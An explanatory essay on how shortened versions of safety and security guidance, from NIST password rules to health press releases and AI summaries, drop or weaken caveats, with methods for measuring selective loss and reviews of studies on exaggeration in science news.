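# How summaries of safety and security guidance lose their caveats

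## What a caveat is and how its loss can be measured

Safety and security guidance tells people how to avoid harm, for example by specifying what dose of a drug to give, when to shut down a machine or how a website should handle passwords. Much of it applies only under certain conditions. A caveat is any part of a text that limits a claim or an instruction, whether a single word such as "may" or a paragraph on who should ignore the advice. Many readers see only an abstract, a headline, a checklist or an AI system's summary, each of which leaves out most of the original. Measuring whether shortening removes caveats more often than it removes the main message requires some agreement on what to count.

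### One password rule and its short versions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on how online services should check that users are who they claim to be. The latest revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), covers password changes in two sentences. The first forbids services from making users change their passwords periodically, and the second requires them to force a change when there is evidence of compromise. Both sentences use "SHALL", NIST's word for a strict requirement. The weaker "SHOULD NOT" marks a practice as "discouraged but not prohibited".

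The document limits the rule in other places too. The rule applies to services that issue and check passwords, not to their users. It covers passwords that a service checks centrally, while a different section covers PINs that unlock a device locally. NIST wrote the guideline for federal information systems. It doesn't apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, and private organizations may follow it voluntarily.

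Shortening all this to "stop changing passwords" removes the exception, so a company that follows the short version might leave stolen passwords in use. It also removes the addressee, so an ordinary user could think the advice applies to them. Advice to users is different. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why constantly changing your passwords may not improve security* tells readers to change a password that is weak or that they may have typed into a phishing site (a fake page built to steal it), and says they can also change one if they feel like it. This advice is compatible with NIST's rule, which restricts only what services may demand, but not with the three-word version.

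Published short versions vary in how they handle the exception for compromised passwords. The headline of PC Gamer's *Forcing users to periodically change their passwords* keeps the words "forcing" and "periodically" but omits the exception. In Malwarebytes' *Your passwords don’t need so many fiddly characters, NIST says*, the heading on resets also omits it. The paragraph underneath restores the exception but limits resets to "only" after a compromise, which would rule out the voluntary changes that NIST allows. ISACA's *NIST’s New Password Rule Book*, on the previous revision, states the exception in seven words, "unless there is evidence of a compromise", so lack of room cannot explain every loss.

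### Kinds of caveat

Caveats come in four kinds, and the password rule contains two of them. A scope condition specifies the people, things or places a claim or rule applies to. The password rule, for example, applies to passwords that are "centrally verified". An exception is a case in which a rule does not apply or is reversed, and evidence of compromise reverses the password rule.

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "possibly". Linguists have studied hedges since at least 1973, when George Lakoff challenged the view that sentences are simply true or false. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea from Lakoff to Fraser, who saw hedges as a way for speakers to signal how committed they are to a statement. An evidence limit states how weak or incomplete the support for a claim is. *Possible or Definite?* (Du,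 Lu and Qu, 2026) quotes a radiology sentence that contains both. It opens with an evidence limit, "limited evaluation due to suboptimal contrast timing", and ends with a hedge, that a clot in the lung "cannot be excluded".

A standing rule is a related restriction that limits how someone may do a task and stays in force until withdrawn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a side constraint in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to email Sarah about running late, but to show every draft before sending from now on. Their test for such a rule is whether removing it leaves the task the same but changes which ways of doing it are acceptable. Its loss is hard to notice because the assistant can still work towards the right goal without it.

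### Omission, false certainty and overgeneralization

The plainest failure is to leave a caveat out. In one example from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of AI risks in court work, a summary correctly reports that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked decision-making capacity, but omits the courts' reasoning and a note that the plaintiff's filing remained procedurally valid. The expert annotator classed this as a failure of retention, not as hallucination, the usual term for content that an AI system makes up. The summary was faithful, meaning that its source supported what it said, but incomplete because it left out something that mattered. A check for faithfulness alone can miss such omissions, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) documents a working check that is explicitly instructed to ignore them.

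A summary can also turn a hedge into a certainty. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) calls this error "Omission of Qualifiers" and gives the example of a summary that changes a firm "may acquire" another to "will acquire". Strictly, this is a substitution rather than an omission. Summaries can also make instructions stronger. The draft of the previous NIST revision that Fortune (2017) covered used only the weaker "should not" for periodic password changes. Covello welcomed that revision before it was final in *New NIST guidelines banish periodic password changes*, where "banish" is too strong because NIST only discouraged the practice.

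Du and colleagues show how to count these two failures separately. They first check whether a diagnosis from the source appears in the new text. If it does, they check whether its stated uncertainty is the same, weaker, stronger or gone. Without the first step, a summary that never mentions a possible pneumonia would score the same as one that reports pneumonia as a fact. Their overall score needs some care because one of its five levels of "uncertainty" is plain negation ("no", "denies"), which accounts for 3,233 of the 9,184 phrases they track and is not a hedge in the sense used here.

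The remaining failure is overgeneralization, in which the summary makes a broader claim than the source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) wrote that if the draft of the current NIST revision took effect, companies as well as government agencies "would have to stop prodding" users to reset passwords. The newspaper noted that the text was a draft, but it presented a voluntary guideline as binding on private firms. This error makes the guidance seem stricter than it is, whereas omitting the compromise exception would make it seem laxer.

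An omission is also an overgeneralization when the missing words limited the claim's scope. But changing words can also broaden a claim, and the claim can become less certain at the same time. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A scientific paper linked fathers' conversations about weight with dieting and unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The version for the public referred to "parents" and "kids" instead, and turned the correlation into a cause, but hedged the causal claim with "could". A single accuracy score would not show that the claim had become broader and causal but also less certain.

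### Selective loss

A missing caveat proves little by itself, because any summary drops most of its source. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, compared the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries that clinicians wrote of them. Of 2.9 million sentences in the notes, the summaries directly stated 5.9% and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. The other 63.5% had no counterpart. (A language model did the sorting, and it agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences.)

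Lin and colleagues therefore count an omission only if the sentence belonged in the summary and the summary does not cover it. They estimate which sentences belong from what clinicians included in the past. This makes the method awkward for studying caveats, because if clinicians habitually leave out some kind of caveat, the method will treat it as dispensable.

Another approach is to compare caveats with main claims from the same source. The retention rate is the share of items of one kind that survive in the shorter text. Dividing one rate by the other gives a measure of selective loss, the loss of caveats at a higher rate than main claims:

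selective-loss ratio = (caveats kept ÷ caveats in the source) ÷ (main claims kept ÷ main claims in the source)

Suppose a guideline contains 10 main claims and 10 caveats, and a summary keeps 8 of the claims and 2 of the caveats. The retention rates are 0.8 for claims and 0.2 for caveats. The ratio of the caveat rate to the claim rate is 0.25, so a caveat was a quarter as likely to be kept as a main claim. A ratio of 1 would mean that the summary kept both at the same rate. A shorter summary that kept 2 claims and 2 caveats would have a ratio of 1, even though it also lost 8 caveats.

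The same figure can be read another way if each caveat belongs to one claim and cannot survive without it. Of the 8 claims that survive, 2 keep their caveat and 6 lose it. Those 6 are more worrying than the claims dropped along with their caveats, because readers see them with no sign that they ever had a limit.

The ratio is a rough measure. With numbers this small, one more surviving caveat would raise it from 0.25 to 0.375. It also gives every caveat equal weight, although missing NIST's compromise exception would leave a service worse off than missing the note on where the guideline discusses phone PINs. And main claims are by definition what a summary should keep, so even a good summary may score somewhat below 1. A stricter test would compare how often summaries keep caveats with how often they keep ordinary details.

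Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, come close to such a test. They passed a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 AI relays, each of which received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts. They ran 100 such chains and tracked 26 items. The place name survived in every chain. Hedges survived in fewer than a quarter of the chains, but so did quotations and percentages, most of which don't limit a claim. The article also had only two hedges, and one of them ("acknowledged concerns") is a doubtful example. In a second experiment, they started from texts that ranged from very tentative to very assertive. The tentative texts became more assertive along the chain, and the assertive ones became more tentative.

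Counts of hedges per thousand words measure density, which can rise even when a summary drops most of the hedges. If a 1,000-word text with 10 hedges is cut to 100 words with 2 hedges, the density doubles from 10 to 20 per thousand, although 8 of the 10 hedges are gone. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a fall from 1.88 to 1.45 hedges per thousand words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after AI writing tools spread. This is not a retention rate, because the later abstracts are not shortened versions of the earlier ones. The result also depends on which words are counted as hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese video transcripts, summarizing made conversational hedges rarer and formal ones more frequent relative to length, so a researcher who counted only formal hedges would have found an increase.

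### Reading the evidence

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, the AI systems that read and write text, such as those behind chatbots. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. When a long task fills the window, some systems replace the earlier history with a summary. This step is called compaction, and the summary can omit a standing rule. Retrieval means finding passages in a larger collection and passing them to the model before it answers. A caveat can be lost if the passage containing it isn't retrieved.

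Many medical and psychological studies report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. It can be much further from 1 than a ratio of rates for the same data. In the example above, the odds of survival are 2 to 8 for caveats and 8 to 2 for main claims, which gives an odds ratio of 0.0625, compared with a selective-loss ratio of 0.25.

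The evidence comes from very different kinds of work, and each kind leaves a different gap.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why caveats might go first, and under what conditions | Whether they do |
| Text comparison | How often a source and its shorter version differ | Why they differ, or whether any reader acted on it |
| Experiments with people | Whether a caveat changes what readers believe or pass on | How common the loss is in ordinary life |
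| Tests of models and agents (models that carry out tasks) | Retention when many systems get the same material | How other models, instructions or texts would fare |
| Audits of search products | What a product returned for certain queries on certain dates | Which step in the software lost the caveat |
| Studies of medical guidelines | Whether practice changed after a guideline or short version appeared | Whether a lost caveat caused the change |
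| Official inquiries | How a lost warning contributed to one failure, in detail | How often such losses do no harm, since those cases rarely lead to an inquiry |

Tests of agents are further complicated because a model may ignore a rule that survived in the summary, or happen to comply with one that did not. Wang and colleagues score separately whether the rule survives and whether the model then acts in line with it.

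Comparing texts requires people or software to judge which claims are broader or more certain, and people disagree. Wührl and colleagues recruited annotators with degrees in or near the relevant field, but the annotators' agreement on which of two findings was more general was only 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on certainty was equally low. Pooling many judgments helps, but a difference of a few percentage points between two studies of this type may come more from the annotators than from the texts.

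## Why shortening a text might remove its caveats first

Cutting a text to a tenth of its length means dropping most of it, but not necessarily the caveats first. If caveats do go first, something must make them seem less valuable than the main claims or harder to keep. Information theory, linguistics and the sociology of science each suggest possible causes. Several could operate at once, but they would produce different patterns of loss.

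### How the price of an error decides what survives

Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. Lossy compression permanently discards information, as when software shrinks a photograph. The rate is the amount of information kept, and the distortion is how far the result differs from the original. For any limit on distortion, the theory gives the lowest possible rate. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the theory also works in reverse, giving the lowest possible distortion for a given rate. Someone with 100 words for a summary faces this second problem.

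The theory doesn't specify how to measure distortion, so whoever applies it must assign a penalty to each possible error, and the best summary depends on those penalties. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, give a small example with four equally likely "texts": 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111. Summarizing 0001 as "0" has a penalty of 1, but summarizing 0000 as "1" has a penalty of 5. With their penalties, using "0" for all four texts gives an average penalty of 1.5 and using "1" gives 2, so "0" is the better choice. If the penalty of 5 were only 1, the average for "1" would fall to 1 and "1" would be the better choice, even with the same texts and available space.

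Suppose a safety instruction comes with one exception and one minor detail, and the summary has room for only one. The exception applies in 2% of cases, and missing it causes 50 units of harm. The detail matters in 20% of cases, and missing it causes 1 unit.

| Item left out | Errors per 100 cases | Average harm per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | 2 | 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 |
| Minor detail | 20 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 |

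Dropping the exception reduces the number of errors from 20 to 2 but raises the harm from 0.2 to 1.0. A summarizer that minimizes errors would therefore drop it, while one that minimizes harm would keep it. Both would drop it only if missing the exception caused less than 10 units of harm.

Even a summarizer that weighs harm correctly can cut an exception because it is too wordy. If the exception took 30 words and each minor detail took 5, six details would fit in the same space and together prevent 1.2 units of harm, more than the exception's 1.0.

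Averages also make rare disasters look small. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, instead uses the worst loss in any single case. By that measure, dropping the exception causes a loss of 50 and dropping the detail a loss of 1, however rare the exception is. The paper also derives a rule that a memory can safely merge two situations only if one action is good enough in both. The short version "stop changing passwords" breaks this rule, because a service with stolen passwords must change them and other services should not.

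The same paper found that selecting memories by how well they match a description is a poor substitute for a method built around decisions. On a benchmark of long conversations, matching recovered 66% of the evidence needed to answer questions, while the decision-based method recovered 83% using the same space. The conversations weren't safety guidance, so we can infer little about whether the missing evidence consisted of caveats.

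Current ways of scoring summaries are closer to counting errors than to measuring harm. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) measures distortion as the percentage of questions about the source that a summary leaves unanswered. Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, but they sort the questions into levels, from general to detailed, and weight them equally within each level. They want a summary to keep the most salient information before "subsidiary details", which could easily include an exception that reverses a rule.

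An evaluation might not penalise a summary for a missing caveat at all. In the method of Gong and colleagues, a language model first condenses each part of the source into a sentence of at most 28 words, then writes questions from those sentences. If a caveat is missing from the sentences, no question covers it, and a summary loses no marks for omitting it. The method also favours short statements when all questions at a level carry equal weight, because keeping the shortest ones lets a summary answer a given number of questions in the fewest words. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether systems graded this way drop more caveats, and their framework allows other weights. But somebody would have to supply those weights, and for most guidance nobody has listed how serious each omission would be.

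### Other reasons a caveat might go first

Summaries may lose caveats because of where they appear in a text. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, a study of scientists at work, found that openly speculative statements appeared most commonly at the end of papers or in private discussion. A summarizer that concentrated on the opening pages would miss the statements at the end because of their position, even if it didn't consider them unimportant. It would also miss main claims made there, so researchers who ignore position could mistake this for a bias against caveats.

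A caveat can also look irrelevant when the summary is written. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) surveys methods for compressing what language models and agents remember. No method can directly measure the harm of leaving something out, because nobody yet knows what the memory will be needed for. The methods therefore use stand-ins, such as how recent an item is or how much weight the model gave it while reading. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that these stand-ins fail in a common way, by irreversibly discarding something needed for a later question. An exception for compromised passwords looks useless until a break-in, and a standing rule is easily dropped because an agent can continue its task without it.

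Under their formula, a summary written before the question is known needs extra information equal to the uncertainty about which question will come. For eight equally likely questions, this is 3 bits, where one bit can record one yes-or-no answer. That looks too low. If the eight questions had unrelated yes-or-no answers, a summary written in advance would need 8 bits to cover them all, 7 more than one written for a known question. General-purpose summaries of guidance with many exceptions may therefore be under more pressure to drop caveats than the formula implies.

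A third pressure comes from generic sentences, which make a claim about a category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "exercise helps teens quit smoking". A generic sentence is shorter than a qualified one and harder to disprove, since a few exceptions don't make it false. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe earlier experiments by Cimpian and colleagues with sentences about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". People often accepted the sentence as true when fewer than half of lorches had purple feathers, but when they heard only the sentence, they inferred that more than 90% did. A writer can therefore drop "some" without writing anything that seems false, and readers may still take away a much broader claim. With real health headlines, however, Clelland and Haigh found only a small difference.

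Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. In the laboratory that Latour and Woolgar describe, one scientist argued from how rats behaved in "the grid test", and a colleague from another field had to ask what the test was. Papers rarely explain such things because insiders take them for granted. Clelland and Haigh make the same point about samples. They say researchers should know that a finding from a limited sample may not hold for everyone, but members of the public may not know this.

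The proposed causes differ in which caveats they put at risk and in what should help.

| Proposed cause | Caveats most at risk | What should improve retention |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all errors equally | Exceptions that are rare but costly to miss | Weighting errors by harm |
| Grading on main points | Caveats that no test question covers | Adding questions about caveats |
| Late position | Those far from the claim they limit | Moving them next to the claim |
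| Apparent irrelevance | Those with no bearing on the present task | Telling the summarizer which cases may arise |
| Generic sentences | Scope conditions, especially in headlines | Requiring words such as "some" |
| Assumed shared context | Limits that insiders know well | Writing for an outsider |

### How qualifiers disappear as scientific claims travel

Sociologists and scholars of rhetoric studied how qualifiers disappear long before language models wrote summaries. Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute, and he and Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types, from speculation (type 1) to knowledge so familiar that nobody states it (type 5). Types 2 and 3 contain what they call modalities, words that comment on the statement itself. For example, "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" is a type 3 statement about a hormone. Replacing "was reported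 to be" with "is" makes it a type 4 statement, the form typical of textbooks.

Latour and Woolgar describe laboratory work as a struggle to persuade colleagues to drop the qualifications, which they call modalities, from one's claims. They traced 62 citations, in 53 later papers, of one of the laboratory's papers on a synthetic substance that inhibits growth hormone in rats. In 31 cases, the later work treated the conclusion as fact. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about a measurement.

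Dropping a qualifier can be correct. Once other laboratories have confirmed a result, a plain statement is more accurate than one with "may". Qualifiers can also come back, as when a referee in Latour and Woolgar's book calls a conclusion "premature". Latour and Woolgar warn that wording is an uncertain guide to how settled a claim is. For example, adding a reference can make a statement look better supported, or less certain because it now depends on someone's work. A researcher who counts missing qualifiers therefore needs to check whether the evidence improved in the meantime.

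*Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compares research reports in the journal *Science* with short notices in a popular magazine from the same publisher (renamed each year, from *Science79* to *Science85*). One 1982 report described a bee that feeds on dead animals. It said the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion, with movements "suggesting" that they pass the food to other workers. The magazine's notice that year stated both as facts. New evidence is a less likely explanation for such changes, because the popular version often followed within months or even days.

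Fahnestock gives two reasons for the change. A short notice has little room for qualifications, and its writer needs them less. Researchers hedge to protect themselves against expert critics, while a popular writer expects no such challenge and wants to celebrate the discovery. The second reason explains changes that lack of room can't. For example, the researcher reported that this bee had lost the structures for carrying pollen, but the notice's writer called it "the only species that cannot carry pollen", which the researcher had not claimed.

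The consequences were more serious in coverage of a 1980 paper by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley on sex differences in mathematics. They wrote that they "favor the hypothesis" of superior male ability, but recognized that their data fitted "numerous alternative hypotheses". Newsweek quoted the hypothesis as their conclusion and cut the words "We favor the hypothesis that". Those words began the sentence, so late position can't explain the cut. The magazine also reported a striking result from a group of only 22 pupils, which the researchers had explicitly excluded when giving their most extreme figures.

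Fahnestock's evidence shows how qualifiers disappear but not how often, because she selected the pairs and didn't count the caveats in them. One pair is a partial counterexample, since its notice about a possible cancer gene said that researchers "believe" they have found a gene that "may" have caused a patient's tumour. Some of the extra certainty came from new material rather than from cuts. In a notice on hibernating bears, the lead researcher made a claim about their metabolism that the original paper didn't contain.

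### What happens when people shorten a text repeatedly

Guidance often passes through several short versions, for example from a full report to an abstract, a press release, a news story and a headline. A bias against caveats that is too small to notice in one comparison can become large over such a chain. If each step keeps 80% of the caveats and 95% of the main claims that reach it, five steps keep 33% of the caveats (0.8⁵) and 77% of the main claims (0.95⁵). The selective-loss ratio, which is the share of caveats kept divided by the share of main claims kept, falls from 0.84 after one step to 0.42 after five.

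This calculation assumes that every caveat faces the same risk at every step, whatever happened before. But some caveats are more prominent than others. If half always survive because they are prominent, and the rest each have a 60% chance of surviving each step, the first step still keeps 80% on average. Five steps keep 54%, because the less prominent caveats tend to be lost early, leaving mostly those that always survive. The risk also varies between steps, since the first may cut a report from 50 pages to one, while a later one copies most of a short text. A writer who returns to the original can also restore a caveat that earlier versions dropped.

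Weakening a caveat in one summary can also make the next summary more likely to drop it. If the first summary reduces "unless there is evidence of compromise" to "in most cases", the next writer has little reason to keep the vaguer phrase.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that when an agent can't recover discarded material, its errors will grow more than proportionally with the number of summaries. If a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, however, the losses shrink with each step, from 20 percentage points at the first to 16 at the second and 8 at the fifth. Both patterns can hold, because an agent may not fail until it has lost several pieces of information. Repeating a caveat in the source also makes losses accelerate at first. If it appears twice and each copy independently has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, both copies are gone in 4% of cases after one summary, 13%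 after two and 24% after three. After five, at least one copy survives in 55% of cases, compared with 33% for a caveat that appears once.

### When leaving a caveat out is reasonable

Leaving out a caveat can be the right choice if the short version has a narrower audience than the original. A leaflet for men doesn't need a drug's exception for pregnancy. This follows from the rule for safe forgetting, since one action now suits every reader. Leaving out the caveat can also be right if the exception still applies to the new audience, but rarely. In the earlier example, if the exception applied to fewer than 0.4% of the new audience's cases instead of 2%, the expected loss from missing it would be less than 0.2 units per case, and the space would be better used for the minor detail.

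Extra text can also drive readers away. Fahnestock quotes a foreword by Albert Einstein, who warned that superficial accounts give readers an illusion of understanding, but also that expert accounts discourage untrained readers from continuing. Suppose an instruction prevents an average of 5 units of harm for each reader who knows its exception and 4 for each reader who doesn't. If 90% of people read a short version without the exception, it prevents 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units per person. A version with the exception prevents more harm than that as long as more than 72% of people read it, so it does better unless the added sentence puts off at least a fifth of the short version's readers.

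That calculation favours keeping short caveats, such as the word "some" or the exception for compromised passwords. Omitting exceptions is easier to justify when a document has dozens of them, each relevant to few readers.

Both arguments depend on facts that the writer may not know. Few writers can measure how many readers stop reading because of an extra sentence, and a text written for one audience may later reach another. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that a memory that can recover what it discarded does better than one of the same size that can't. A link to the full guidance lets readers recover what the summary left out, but someone who sees no sign of an exception has little reason to follow the link.

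## Comparing scientific papers with their press releases and news stories

Measuring how often popular accounts of research drop its qualifiers takes a complete or random set of papers and what other people wrote about each one, rather than hand-picked pairs like Fahnestock's. Health research is convenient to study because much of it reaches the news through press releases, the short accounts that universities and journals send to journalists. Researchers can compare a release with both the paper and the news story to see whether a change first appeared in the release or in the story.

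Press releases are also linked to news coverage in archaeology. According to *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, US news outlets covered 70% of the papers that had a release on EurekAlert!, a US distribution service, and 22% of those that didn't. Part of that gap may exist because press officers choose the papers most likely to interest journalists.

### Grading the strength of a claim

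*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) collected the 462 health-related press releases about published studies that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. It matched them with the original papers and with 668 stories in the national press.

Coders graded advice on four levels, from none to explicit advice aimed at the reader. For studies that found only a correlation, they graded causal claims on seven levels. The top five, from weakest to strongest, were "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". For studies of animals or cells, they noted whether a text made the result sound as if it applied to people, as in "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby".

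For causal claims, the coders compared the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion with the headline and first two sentences of the release and of each story. If the release or story ranked higher on the causal scale than the paper, they counted it as exaggerated. Moving up the scale usually means losing a hedge or an evidence limit, and omitting that a study was done in mice means losing a scope condition. Each set of texts took three to four hours to code. A second person recoded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the original coding 91% of the time.

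The paper is the baseline, so a release that repeats an overstated claim from its paper doesn't count as exaggerated. The coders also put releases that claimed less than their papers in the same category as releases that matched them.

### How often releases went further than the papers

The group then applied the method to journals. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) coded 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Science* and *Nature*, and 582 news stories. The group later repeated the university study in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), using 348 releases from the same 20 universities from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

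| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with exaggerated advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Releases with exaggerated causal claims | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Releases that extended animal or cell results to people | 36% | 11% | 21% |
| Stories with exaggerated advice, after exaggerated / other releases | 58% / 17% | 46% / 25% | 49% / 60% |
| Stories with exaggerated causal claims, after exaggerated / other releases | 81% / 18% | 80% / 26% | 82% / 16% |
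| Stories that extended animal or cell results to people, after exaggerated / other releases | 86% / 10% | too few to analyse | 72% / 9% |

Each percentage is a share of only the releases to which the question applied. For example, the 40% for university advice is 85 of the 213 releases where the paper, the release or a news story gave any advice.

The results for causal claims are the most consistent. In all three samples, about four in five news stories contained exaggerated causal claims when the press release did, compared with about one in five when it didn't. The odds ratios were 20, 11 and 24.

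In the replication, exaggerated advice in press releases was no longer linked to exaggerated advice in news stories, which was slightly more common when the release had not exaggerated. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration explains this. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease but gave no advice, coders would have to count a press officer's warning not to eat too much of it as exaggeration. Because the measure can count added caution as exaggeration, it is weak evidence about lost caveats.

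The results for animal research suggest that writers leave out some caveats for reasons other than lack of space. Researchers and press officers told the group that some universities avoided mentioning animals to keep attention away from their laboratories. From 2012, many UK institutions signed public commitments to be open about animal research, including in press releases. The share of university releases that extended animal or cell results to people fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014–15. The timing is the only evidence linking the commitments to this fall, but it fits the idea that some writers had left out "in mice" deliberately and could put it back.

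### How much changes before a journalist sees the text

The odds ratios show that stories are more likely to be exaggerated when the release is, but not what share of exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The 2014 study's figures allow an estimate. For causal claims, 81% of the 92 stories that followed exaggerated releases were exaggerated, compared with 18% of the 169 that followed other releases. That makes about 75 and 30 exaggerated stories, so roughly seven in ten followed a release that was already exaggerated. The same calculation gives about three-quarters for advice and 86% for animal and cell research, so most of the exaggeration was there before a journalist saw the text.

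For journal releases, the estimate falls to 55% for causal claims and 23% for advice. Journals exaggerated advice less often, so most of the exaggerated advice in the news followed releases whose advice was not exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues conclude that the release appears to be the main source of exaggeration in this kind of news, but their figures don't support that for advice in journal releases.

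Some overstatement begins in the paper itself. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40% of 168 papers based on correlational evidence made causal claims. Because scientists usually approve the press releases about their work, Sumner and colleagues hold them responsible for most of the exaggeration in university releases. Journalists sometimes leave out a release's exaggeration. In the 2014 study, 19% of the news stories based on releases with exaggerated causal claims made no stronger claim than the paper did.

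### What happened to explicit caveats

A press release can have an exaggerated claim in its first lines and a warning further down, so Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff also looked for explicit caveats. A typical caveat, about a population study, was that "it cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". Because caveats were rare, they combined the university and journal releases from 2011.

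| | Advice | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a caveat | 29 of 188 (15%) | 62 of 428 (14%) |
| Releases that led to news, with / without a caveat | 48% / 56% | 63% / 47% |
| Stories with a caveat, when the release had one / had none | 47% / 8.5% | 46% / 10% |
| Odds ratio for a caveat in the story | 9.5 | 7.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the odds ratios as 9.6 and 9.5. The table uses those from the results section, which match the percentages.)

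About 15% of the press releases contained a caveat, so about 85% gave journalists none to pass on. These figures don't show what share of the papers' caveats the releases kept, because the coders looked for caveats in releases and stories but not in papers. Comparing releases with stories comes closer to measuring retention. Stories were far more likely to include a caveat when the release had one, but more than half of the stories based on such releases still had none.

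Journalists seem to have dropped caveats in press releases about as often as they dropped justifications, which are statements that support a claim, such as a note that the researchers had allowed for the effect of body weight. When a release contained a caveat, 47% of stories included one for advice and 46% included one for causal claims. The figures for justifications were 42% and 48%. The comparison is rough, since the coders checked whether a story had any caveat or justification, not whether it had the same one as the release.

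Press officers might leave out caveats for fear of losing coverage, but the study's results are somewhat reassuring. For causal claims, releases with caveats led to news more often than those without, by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 29). For advice, releases with caveats led to news less often, by 8 points, but the interval runs from 28 points lower to 12 points higher, so a substantial loss of coverage remains possible. Only 14 releases with caveated advice led to any news. The odds ratio of 9.5 rests on those 14, and its interval runs from 2.8 to 32.

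Exaggeration didn't reliably bring more coverage. None of the comparisons in the three UK samples showed a significant gain, and journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%). Bratton and colleagues cite an exception, a study of 129 Dutch university releases by Schat and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

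### What coding after the fact cannot settle

All these comparisons use existing texts, and releases with caveats may differ from the rest in other ways. Press officers might add caveats mainly when they already expect a story to do well, which would hide any loss of coverage. A press officer and a journalist could also independently exaggerate a tempting result in the same way. Only an experiment that changes the wording of releases, such as a later randomized trial, can separate these explanations. Journalists might also start to ignore caveats if most releases had them.

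The results also depend on the scale. Adams and colleagues later found that readers don't consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" in order of strength. The Cardiff group then stopped counting moves between such phrases and treated only "can cause" and plain causal statements as overstatement. On this narrower scale, the overstatement rate for the 2011 university releases fell from 33% to 19%, although the link between releases and news remained.

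Bratton and colleagues used the narrower scale to check whether releases improved after the 2014 study, which appeared that December and attracted wide attention. They compared the first half of 2014 with the first half of 2015, using only studies whose papers had not themselves overstated the result. They removed references to the year so that the coders wouldn't know which period each text came from. The share of releases that overstated the result fell from 28% to 13%. The rate in 2011 was 19%, so the first half of 2014 may have been unusually bad, and the group acknowledges that chance could explain the drop.

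Overstatement in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The group calculates that even if journalists were simply following the releases, overstatement in the news would have fallen only to about 22%. Some stories overstate even when the release doesn't, and others correct releases that do, so halving overstatement in releases would remove only about a quarter of it from the news.

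### Evidence that news is less certain than abstracts

A result in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) seems to contradict all this. Pei and Jurgens had people rate the certainty of about 1,550 scientific findings on a six-point scale and trained a language model to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect.

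Counting hedge words would have been a poor substitute for asking people to rate certainty. Raters gave "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" only 1.5 out of 6 for certainty, though it contains none of the hedge words on the study's list. Across all the rated findings, the number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with certainty.

Software then matched sentences in US news stories with sentences in the abstracts of the papers they covered if they had enough words in common, which produced 6,586 pairs. In a manual check of 70 pairs, 63 described the same finding. After adjusting for field, journal, sentence length and other factors, Pei and Jurgens found that the news sentences expressed less certainty than those in the abstracts.

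The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.03 points on the six-point scale. Pei and Jurgens say that journalists may "play down" certainty, but a difference this small is almost no change on average. The 15 example pairs they print suggest a larger difference, because every news version contains "may" or "might" and none of the abstract versions does. These examples are too one-sided to be typical of pairs with such a small average difference.

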